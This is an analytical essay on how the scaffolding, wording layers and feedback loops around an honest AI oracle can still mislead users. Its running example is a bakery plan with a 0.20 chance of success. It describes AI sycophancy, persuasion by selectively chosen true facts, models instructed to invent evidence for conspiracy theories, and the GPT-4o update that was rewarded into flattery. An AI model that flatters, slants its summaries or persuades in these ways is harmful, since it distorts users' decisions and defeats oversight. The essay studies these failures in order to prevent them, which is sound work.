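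Such vague words leave room for flattery, though. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The bakery's 20% falls inside that range. A wording layer could therefore tell a hopeful user that matching her salary is "possible" and a doubtful one that it is "unlikely", and both words would be defensible. But the hopeful user would typically think the chance was about twice as high as the oracle's figure.

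Ordinary code could choose the word instead. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, have assembled the probabilities people attach to 115 expressions, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. A scaffold could look up the expression whose probability is closest to q and require the wording layer to use it. The paper's own method, VOCAL, instead learns from a model's record of right and wrong answers how much confidence each of that model's phrases deserves. That helps people interpret a model's hedges, but a wording layer needs the probabilities people attach to expressions because its readers are human.

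### Letting the oracle choose the words

Developers who distrust language models might want the oracle to write the reply itself. It cannot write sentences, but it can estimate how likely a person is to use each possible next word. In Claim 4.9 of their safety paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model can "in principle" be recovered from a Predictor that approximates its training target well, but they have not tested this.

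Their construction turns each possible next word into a statement. Suppose the context x describes a friend of the user who knows about the 0.20 and is writing back to her, and the reply so far is "Your plan is". To consider the word "exciting", the scaffold asks how probable it is that the friend's reply begins "Your plan is exciting". That statement is true if the friend writes any of the countless complete replies with this opening, so it amounts to a very long list of replies joined by "or". In general, if s is the text so far and w is a candidate for the next word, the scaffold obtains

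p(w | s, x) = Q(the reply begins with s followed by w | x, the reply begins with s).

The scaffold does this for every word in the vocabulary, picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to s, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of the whole reply, so the scaffold produces each reply with the probability that Q assigns to the friend writing it.

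This fully restores imitation. If Q estimates that 60% of friends would continue with "exciting" and 15% with "risky", the scaffold will write "exciting" four times as often as "risky", even though Q gives the plan only a 0.20 chance of matching her salary. The 60% may still be an excellent forecast of how friends talk. If x includes the user's hopes, the reply will depend on them as much as human replies do, and I(T; U | q) will be as large as it is among the people imitated.

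The problem extends beyond flattery to deception and self-preservation. LawZero argues that contextualization keeps the Predictor from learning to imitate these patterns in human writing. But Q has to model them to predict what people write. A scaffold that samples one word after another from Q would reproduce them, even if Q met every requirement in the safety paper. Bengio and colleagues offer the claim that Q can be sampled this way as reassurance that their design loses none of a language model's abilities. That argument is fair, but it also means that the text can be dishonest even when the Predictor is honest.

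A layer built this way would imitate people rather than a commercial assistant, which might be an improvement. In the general advice questions studied by Cheng and colleagues, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, less often than the models did. However, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, those people were professional advice columnists and writers of top-voted Reddit comments. They were writing for strangers, and a friend of the bakery user might be much kinder about her plan.

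The description of the writer in x therefore matters a great deal. "An actuary writing to a client she has never met" would probably produce a drier reply than "a close friend". Auditors could read that description, but they could not tell from it which habits of speech would come with it.

It would be better to ask the oracle about readers instead of writers. A language model could draft several replies, and for each one the scaffold could ask Q for the probability of a statement such as "After reading this reply, the user will put her chance of matching her salary between 15% and 25%." The scaffold would discard drafts for which that probability was low. Choosing text by its effect on someone's beliefs is also how persuasion works, so the code would have to fix the target at q and prevent the language model from influencing it.

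### Training or instructing the layer to be neutral

Developers might be able to prevent this by training or telling a wording layer to be neutral, but an operator could also make it much more flattering with a single sentence. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the instruction to build up the participant's confidence raised the advantage of supporting arguments over the whole conversation from 29 to 59 percentage points.

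Making this model less flattering seems harder. Dubois and colleagues found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helped less than having a separate model turn the user's assertion into a question. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern for framing when they compared an instruction to reason from the underlying probabilities with an input that always stated the chances of both success and failure. The table gives results for three models on conversational prompts.

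| Treatment | Recommendation changed with framing | Average shift in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| Instruction to use the underlying probabilities | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.010 |

When the researchers repeated an untreated prompt with the same framing, the recommendation still differed 7.1% of the time. Stating both probabilities therefore reduced the effect of framing to about the level of random variation. A scaffold could easily adopt this fix by always passing on "20% that it matches her salary, 80% that it does not", in that order. However, the study measured whether advice was consistent, and consistent advice can still be bad. It also did not measure flattery, and its prompts did not express a hope for any particular answer.

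Telling the model to use a neutral tone would probably achieve little. A machine-like style did not weaken the effects in the *Science* experiments, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that flattering language predicted people's choices less well than the share of supporting arguments did. An answer such as "You have a one-in-five chance. Three considerations favour proceeding" is neutral in tone but as one-sided as praise for the user's courage.

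Training can target the choice of words more directly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that links ranges of confidence to hedging phrases, based on how people interpret 35 expressions on average, and trains a model to use the matching phrase. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that this method improved the calibration of models' hedges. The method uses the model's confidence in its own answer, but a developer could use q instead. The training would then teach the layer to choose a suitable word for 0.20, but it might not stop the layer from also telling the user that they are brave.

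The surest way to remove user-dependent slant is to withhold the user's opinions from the wording layer, which requires no training. If the layer receives only the statement, q, and the preferred language and reading level, its reply cannot depend on anything else about the user, so I(T; V | q, L) is zero for that statement whatever habits the language model has. Fixed templates go further by removing the language model as well.

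A layer that never sees the user's message gives a more impersonal service, because it cannot answer her worry about her landlord or notice that she is upset. The statement itself may still reveal her hopes if the translator has phrased it the way she did. Even a language model that knows nothing about the user can flatter her, because people who ask about opening a bakery usually want to open one. If readers of "a real one-in-five chance, and it takes courage to go after it" estimate her chance at 0.30 on average, the reply overstates it by 0.10, and the developers still have to remove that error even if every user gets the same reply.

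## Explanations and summaries that mislead with true statements

A user who learns that her bakery has a 0.20 chance of matching her salary will probably want to know why. Dozens of true statements may be relevant, but she will read only a few, so software has to select which ones to show her. In the Scientist AI, the Explainer does much of this selection.

### How the Explainer works

Bengio and colleagues define the Explainer as a trained model that proposes a small set of statements relevant to a query. It can also propose how the statements fit together, for example as a chain in which each one bears on the next. The Predictor, not the Explainer, judges whether they are true. For the salary question, the procedure might run as follows:

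1. The Explainer proposes the statement "The landlord will keep the rent low."
2. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.5.
3. The system picks "true" or "false" at random, with those odds.
4. The Predictor takes the picked answer as given and estimates the chance that the bakery matches her salary. It returns 0.35 if the rent stays low and 0.05 if it does not.
5. The system repeats these steps, with other statements too, and averages the results.

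Over many rounds with this one statement, the average would settle near 0.20.

During training, the proposed statements let the Predictor learn about things that no record states directly. In use, the average can be more accurate than the Predictor's direct answer, much as a proof sketch can make a mathematician more confident in a conjecture. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". The system can also return the statements with its probability as an explanation.

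If the Predictor is coherent, the average is the same whichever statement the Explainer chooses, so a statement about a rival bakery opening nearby would also lead to 0.20. A real Predictor's averages would differ somewhat, as those of several language models did in Potash's tests, so the Explainer could still move the number a little by proposing statements whose probabilities the Predictor estimates poorly. The Explainer has much more influence over what the user reads, because one user would see an explanation about her rent and another would see one about competition.

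### What the neutral check covers

Because the Predictor judges every proposed statement, Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the system "sometimes generates misleading or self-serving arguments". They compare the two components to provers and verifiers in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful prover.

Bengio and colleagues also expect the training objective to penalise explanations that look plausible but don't support their conclusions, because the probabilities of their statements will be inconsistent. They expect any scheming in the system's reasoning to appear in the statements, where auditors could read it, although they concede that some of what the Predictor has learned may never be expressed in words.

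These are good reasons to trust the number, but they don't protect the reader the way a proof does. If four lemmas prove a theorem, a fifth true lemma can't undo the proof, whereas one more true statement about a bakery can turn its likely success into likely failure.

Suppose ten true and independent facts bear on the bakery. Four, such as the school across the road, each double the odds of success. The other six, such as the car park that closes next year, each halve them. A reader who starts at even odds and learns k favourable facts and m unfavourable ones should end at odds of 2^(k−m) to 1. All ten facts give odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.20. The four favourable facts alone give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

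| Facts the reader sees | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 4 favourable | 0.94 |
| 4 favourable, 2 unfavourable | 0.80 |
| 4 favourable, 4 unfavourable | 0.50 |
| 4 favourable, 6 unfavourable | 0.20 |
| 6 unfavourable | 0.02 |

The second row leaves the reader with a figure four times the correct one, even though it might look like a fair summary that includes some drawbacks.

Every statement in the table would pass a check by the Predictor, because they are all true. Repeating four of the ten facts would also leave its estimate at 0.20, because all ten are already in the query's context or its training data. The check therefore shows what someone with all the evidence should conclude, but the reader has only those four facts and may conclude something very different.

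The Explainer could produce such a selection without trying to please the user. Its job is to propose statements that improve the Predictor's estimate, and a fact the estimate already accounts for cannot improve it. The Explainer may therefore have little incentive to mention the car park, even if that is what the user most needs to know about.

Printing the 0.20 next to the four favourable facts would help only if she takes it as the final answer, in which case the facts do no harm. If she instead thinks it is the success rate of bakeries in general, she will adjust it for the four facts about her own, multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 16 and arriving at 0.80. She would then be counting the favourable facts twice, because the 0.20 already reflects them. The wording "20%, and here are four facts about your bakery" fits either reading.

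### Persuading a reader who knows the method

Selecting evidence can sway even a reader who knows exactly how it was selected. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and their standard example is a trial. A judge thinks the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and will convict if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which investigation to run, but must by law report its full result.

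Suppose the prosecutor chooses a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, the test points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows these rates, so a result that points to guilt raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%, which is enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor wins convictions against 60% of defendants without lying, even though everyone in the courtroom knows that only 30% are guilty.

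The prosecutor can change the judge's decisions but not the judge's average belief, which is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30. A bank that lends to new businesses could design its explanations the same way, so that the applicants it calls "promising" have just enough chance of success to sign for a loan. If that chance were 50% and the bank told them so, half of them would succeed, and a calibration test would detect no error.

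### When a sceptical reader can correct for omissions

The prosecutor must report everything he finds, whereas the writer of a summary can leave things out. Disclosure theory, a branch of economics, predicts that a sceptical reader will infer that the omitted information is unfavourable. Suppose restaurants receive hygiene grades from A to D and may decide whether to display them. Those with an A will display it. Customers then assume that a restaurant with no grade on display has a B at best, so the B restaurants gain by displaying theirs too, and then the C restaurants. Eventually only the D restaurants display nothing, and customers can infer their grade.

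The bakery user could reason the same way. If she knew that there were ten facts and that the writer would show her every favourable one, she would infer that the missing six were unfavourable and arrive at 0.20 herself.

She probably doesn't know either of these things. Suppose that after reading the summary she thinks it equally likely that there are no more facts and that there are six unfavourable ones. Her estimate should then be (0.94 + 0.20)/2 = 0.57, still almost three times too high. She may also not know that the summary leans towards "yes", especially if the product advertises a neutral oracle. And because every summary leaves out most of the facts just to be short, she can infer much less from an omission than from an empty restaurant window.

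People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Someone who opens one bakery in her life will get hardly any such feedback.

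Developers could try to prompt this suspicion themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a short warning that language models can sound confident while presenting information selectively. One version also states which side the developers instructed the AI to argue. A product built around an oracle could easily include the general warning, but the specific one would be much harder to write because nobody may know which way a particular summary leans. A general warning could also make readers far too pessimistic if they assumed the writer had hidden six bad facts when the four favourable ones were all there was.

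### How much true statements can persuade

The best evidence on what makes AI persuasive comes from politics, and it suggests that AI persuades mainly by presenting facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to persuade the person and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies.

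Offering facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to fit the listener's values, did worse than that plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, while tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points in total.

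Fact-checkers in this study rated about 19% of the claims inaccurate, and the fact-heavy strategy made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. However, the falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people. A Llama model told to use fabricated information was not significantly more persuasive. Across the study, inaccurate claims had no evident effect beyond adding to the total number of claims.

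A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did across 18,978 conversations. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

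Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well. An oracle that removed every false claim would therefore leave a persuader with most of its material. The effects faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring for opinions on policy, but less so for decisions people act on quickly, such as resigning from a job the next morning.

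Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to testing such a filter. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The table compares two groups in which GPT-4o was instructed to argue for the theory.

| Instruction | Claims rated false | Change in belief (0–100 scale) |
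|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence allowed | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Accurate arguments only | 5.9% | +4.6 |

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate removed well over half of the effect. Some of that reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as before. A few false claims remained, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of purely true statements. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with this instruction, belief rose by about 5 points.

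Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth, the truth of each separate claim, from global truth, the truth of the conclusion that the claims support. The Predictor's check on individual statements covers only local truth. In their study, after GPT-4o had used invented evidence, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims brought belief down to slightly below where it had started. If every claim had been true, the correction would have had to supply the missing facts instead.

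Unlike an Explainer, all these models had instructions to persuade. The experiments therefore show what an operator with a goal could achieve by choosing which facts to present, but they are little help in estimating how often an ordinary explanation would mislead by accident.

### Summaries written for an institution with a goal

In a more ordinary case, a company that wants its product to sell asks for a summary. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as one about an investment or a course of study. Each scenario gave the models three favourable and three unfavourable facts to treat as true. Every model summarised the facts twice, once as neutral decision support and once for an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment, and was never told to deceive.

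The researchers then compared the two summaries. In the table, zero means no change, and a positive score means the second summary favoured the institution more.

| Model | Which facts it included | Space given to each side | Order | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek v4, with reasoning | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

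The models hardly ever dropped a fact to suit the goal. Llama's omission score of 0.03 was the highest of the 12 configurations, or about one extra omission in every eleven summaries. The models changed order and framing much more, moving favourable facts towards the front and softening the wording of costs, for example by turning a maximum of $8,900 into "just $8,900". Reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. Giannouris and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning, and three distorted more on average with it.

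This is only partly reassuring about omission, because six short facts fit easily into a summary and the models had no need to choose among them. An Explainer that can draw on hundreds of true statements has to leave out nearly all of them. Order can also have the same effect as omission if people stop reading early. If the ten bakery facts are listed with the four favourable ones first, a reader who stops after six will have seen four good facts and two bad ones, and she will put her chance at 0.80.

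### Asking the oracle what the reader will believe

A scaffold can guard against flattering words by using the Predictor to estimate what a user will believe after reading a reply. It could run the same check on a set of facts. If B(S) is the probability that a typical reader would hold after reading summary S, the error |B(S) − q| should be small. For the four favourable facts, the error is 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, so the scaffold would reject the summary even though every line of it is true.

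This test is clearly better than checking the statements one by one, but many different summaries can pass it. One favourable fact and three unfavourable ones give exactly 0.20, and there are 80 ways to choose them from the ten. Two unfavourable facts alone also give 0.20. A reader of that last summary would have the right probability but a poor understanding of her prospects, because she would not know about the school across the road or any other strength she could build on. If the summary also left out a high rent that she could still negotiate, she would miss her best chance of improving the odds.

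The scaffold should therefore query several beliefs at once, such as what she will think about her savings, the rent and the competition. Someone has to write that list, and the summary can still leave out anything missing from it.

It is also unclear how well any AI can predict what a reader will take from a selective text. *RCMN* (2026) uses 2,216 examples to test whether language models can identify what makes a public message misleading. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of real cases a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are real.

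| Kind of fault | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Omission or selective presentation | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Both models were worse at recognising omission than exaggeration, probably because a detector has to know what is missing. The Predictor might have an advantage if its data contained the missing facts, but nobody has tested a Predictor on this task.

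### Showing the facts on the other side

A simpler rule would make the scaffold show the strongest statements against whatever conclusion the explanation supports. To find them, it would have to measure how much each fact should move a reader. It could query the Predictor about an unnamed bakery, first with no details and then with only the detail that a nearby car park is closing. If the probability fell from 0.50 to 0.33, the fact would have halved the odds, a log-odds change of −0.69. Adding the fact to the original query wouldn't measure this, because the Predictor already has it.

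In the bakery example, adding one opposing fact to the four favourable ones would lower the reader's estimate only from 0.94 to 0.89. A summary with room for just a few facts might do better to include a count, such as "Four facts favour the plan and six count against it." A sceptical reader would then know that other facts exist and which way they point, which she didn't know before. A count works less well when facts differ in strength, and the scaffold would then have to report the total weight on each side.

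The results from Giannouris and colleagues suggest two further precautions. Ordinary code could sort the facts by weight, so that no language model controls the order. It could also print each statement in the exact words the Predictor judged, which would prevent wording like "just $8,900".

None of this helps with a fact that the Explainer never proposes. Developers could run the Explainer a second time with instructions to look only for statements that lower the probability, or train a separate Explainer to do this.

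### Debate between two provers

Two components that search for opposite kinds of evidence resemble debate, an AI safety research method in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Fornasiere and colleagues cite debate as one adaptation of the prover-and-verifier idea. They also cite prover-estimator debate, a newer version that aims to prevent obfuscation, where a dishonest side wins by making its argument too complicated to check.

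Debate suits the problem of omission because each side has a reason to supply what the other leaves out. If both sides can speak for as long as they like, they will state all ten bakery facts between them, and the reader will arrive at 0.20. The conspiracy experiment also suggests that debate could help, since a second, corrective conversation undid the effect of the first. However, those participants also learned that the AI had misled them, which a debate would not tell them.

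The limit on how many facts each side of the debate may state can change the reader's conclusion. If the limit is four, she sees four good facts and four bad ones and concludes that her chance is 0.50. With a limit of five, the favourable side runs out of facts first and she arrives at 0.33. Only a limit of six or more gives the right answer. Giving both sides equal time pulls the reader towards even odds regardless of the evidence, just as a televised debate can make a fringe theory look like one side of a real controversy.

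Without any limits, the more prolific debater could overwhelm the other with claims, which would bring back the advantage of volume that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments. Limiting the words for each fact but not the number of facts might avoid both problems if the scaffold also merged duplicates, such as "The car park is closing" and "Drivers will have nowhere to park".

Ten short facts are easy to read. If there were three hundred, the two sides would again have to choose which ones to include, and the reader would need the 0.20 printed underneath to know that the two columns were not equally strong.

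## How user feedback and memory train the outer layers to please

A product can become more flattering each month even if the oracle never changes after launch. Developers keep retraining the language models around the oracle, rewriting their instructions and comparing versions, and they usually judge the results partly by how users react. If users react better to encouragement, the replies will become more encouraging, even though the oracle still gives the bakery a 0.20 chance of matching the user's salary.

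Users' approval can reach the outer layers in at least four ways:

- Developers train the wording layer or the question translator on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
- The wording layer writes several drafts, and a preference model, which predicts the reply people will like best, picks one.
- The company gives two versions of the product to different groups of users (an A/B test) and keeps the version whose users come back more often.
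- Staff rewrite a language model's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, after users complain that the product is discouraging.

The effect on the translator would be especially hard to spot, because every probability it passes on would still be correct. If users give more thumbs-ups to the survival statement's 0.55 than to the salary statement's 0.20, training on ratings will teach the translator to pick the survival statement.

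### Choosing the best of eight drafts

A preference model can increase flattery without any retraining. Suppose that 20% of the wording layer's drafts flatter the user, independently of one another, and that the preference model always picks a flattering draft if there is one. With eight drafts, the chance that at least one flatters is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83.

83% of users receive flattery, although the layer writes it in only 20% of its drafts. An auditor who read a random sample of drafts would find the 20% rate, and would find nothing wrong when testing the oracle.

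Real preferences are weaker than this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far replies agreed with users in three collections of human choices between replies. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The two replies were equally agreeable in the rest, so when they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. A selector with that preference, choosing between two drafts, would raise the rate of flattery only from 20% to about 23%.

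A weak preference for flattery can add up over repeated training. If developers retrained the wording layer on the winning drafts, and it learned to flatter as often as those drafts did, about 58% of its drafts would be flattering after ten rounds. This calculation is too harsh because it treats all agreement as flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and they argue that this weakens the common theory that human ratings simply teach models to flatter.

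The preference for agreeable replies also depends on who is choosing. For moral and interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the reply they prefer. It trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries made the choices. A commercial product's users are probably more like the Arena voters.

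A model can still learn to please users when an AI judge replaces their feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that emphasised one of these values or its opposite. After 10 training steps, the two groups of models differed by 0.3 percentage points in how often they failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values failed to do so in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the others.

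The effect is modest, and the researchers chose 20 values that were likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random gave effects in both directions. But a developer who wanted a "supportive" wording layer would be choosing one of the values that produced the effect.

### Which loops consequence-invariance covers

Bengio and colleagues apply the ban on rewarding consequences only to the Predictor's training objective, its update rule and the choice between its saved versions. The ban does not cover the other layers.

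| Use of users' approval | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ratings in the Predictor's training objective | Yes |
| An A/B test that decides which Predictor to keep | Yes |
| Ratings that train the translator or wording layer | No |
| A preference model that picks between drafts | No |
| An A/B test between wording layers | No |
| Changes to a system prompt after complaints | No |

Companies could easily break the ban on selecting Predictors by their consequences by accident, because they usually test whole products. If two versions contain different Predictors and the company keeps the version that users return to more often, it has broken the ban, even if the staff thought they were comparing tones of voice.

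The rule that the scaffold's choices must follow explicit, audited criteria applies to picking a draft. Bengio and colleagues do not list user approval among the acceptable criteria, but their list only gives examples. "Send the draft with the highest approval score" is an explicit criterion, and an auditor could confirm that the code follows it.

An honest oracle could even make this kind of flattery more effective. For each of the eight drafts, the scaffold could ask the oracle for the probability of "The user will give this reply a thumbs-up" and send the draft with the highest one. More accurate estimates would help the scaffold pick replies that please the user, even though the oracle would gain nothing from the result.

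### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval changing a product is an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI published a short account of it within days and a longer one on 2 May.

After initial training on text, OpenAI trains its models on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score each response on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

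Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. The resulting model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

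OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the model's sycophancy. The model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

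The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day. The new rewards had outweighed OpenAI's published rules for its models, which, Fortune noted, already told them not to flatter users.

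Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later investigated the episode for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to The Decoder's summary, a version called "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway. The Decoder adds that the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

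OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. A company with an oracle could also compare the oracle's number with what people believe after reading each version's replies, which OpenAI could not do. If readers' average estimate of the bakery's chance rose from 0.21 with the old version to 0.30 with the new one, while the oracle's number stayed at 0.20, the company would know before launch that the new version misled people. The test would not detect a reply that fuelled a user's anger at her landlord, because no probability would change.

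### The pressure to bring approval back

OpenAI kept using such signals after the rollback. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off access to the older model, which caused a large user backlash, according to Platformer. In October, The Decoder reported, OpenAI restored a warmer tone because people missed it. In a December memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

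The Journal also described how those signals had shaped GPT-4o, in a passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. So a company that gave up such training might lose little accuracy but could lose users to a competitor that kept it.

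By October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta were proposing to collect preferences from more representative groups of people and rebalance the data before training, so that rewards for agreement are not concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting. This would reduce the bias toward agreement in a product trained on preferences, but it would not help if the company then chose between the finished versions by counting return visits.

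### What memory adds

The Predictor has no memory, but the chat layer has to keep earlier messages to follow a conversation, and many products also store a profile of the user. This information can change what the translator and the wording layer write without retraining.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They gave the models no context, a student's chat history, or a profile that a model had generated from that history. The table shows how often the models failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and how many percentage points each kind of context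 added.

| Model | No context | Chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

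They also found that models can slant an answer towards opinions the user didn't state in the question. They asked two models to explain government policies and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their politics. The match improved only when the model could infer a student's views from the chat history, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Deleting "I'm hoping for a yes" from the bakery message would therefore not be enough to prevent a slanted answer if the wording layer could read six months of enthusiastic messages about bread.

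The content of a conversation seems to affect a model's inappropriate agreement more than its length does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding (32,000 tokens, or pieces of words) lowered it by 1.5 points. A personal conversation of the same length raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different invented user.

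The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was much smaller than those Jain and colleagues found for three of their models. The two studies used different models, questions and definitions of sycophancy, so the figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

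Stored facts about a user's expertise are another risk. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models defer to beliefs, identities and claims of expertise in a user's stored profile, even when the question is objective and doesn't ask for the user's view. If the bakery user remarked months ago that she "knows the food business" and her profile still includes it, a translator might accept her sales forecast as fact.

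Memory could also cause the product's own flattery to be used as evidence. Suppose the wording layer outputs that she has "a real chance", and the software that maintains her profile shortens this to "The bakery plan is promising." If the translator later enters that sentence in the context x as a fact, the oracle may return a probability higher than 0.20. Recording the sentence as something the product wrote would let the oracle discount it.

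### Keeping approval out, and what it costs

The strictest remedy is to ban approval as a signal in every layer, which means no training on ratings, no preference models and no A/B tests that reward return visits. Developers would still need some way to tell good replies from bad ones. They could score a reply only on how faithfully it conveys the released number, for example with

score = −(B − q)²,

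where q is the oracle's number and B is the average probability that volunteers give after reading the reply. A reply that leaves them at 0.30 when q is 0.20 scores −0.01, and one that leaves them at 0.21 scores −0.0001.

Using this score to choose among eight drafts would reduce flattery. If flattering drafts always distorted readers' estimates and other drafts never did, the user would see a flattering draft only when all eight flattered her. If each draft had a 20% chance of flattering her, the chance of that would be 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000.

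The scoring rule would let some flattery through. Readers told "There is a 20% chance, and I admire your courage" may still estimate the chance at exactly 0.20, so the score would neither reward nor penalise the compliment. The wording layer might also learn phrases that volunteers understand correctly but hopeful users misread. The rule appears to be untested, so it is unclear how serious these problems would be.

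A complete ban would also throw away useful information. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the bakery case, it might mean the translator answered a question about survival when the user meant salary. Staff could read such complaints and correct real mistakes without using the ratings as a reward. But they might also soften the system prompt because the complaints were unpleasant. To prevent this, the company could require every prompt change to pass the same test of readers' estimates as a new model.

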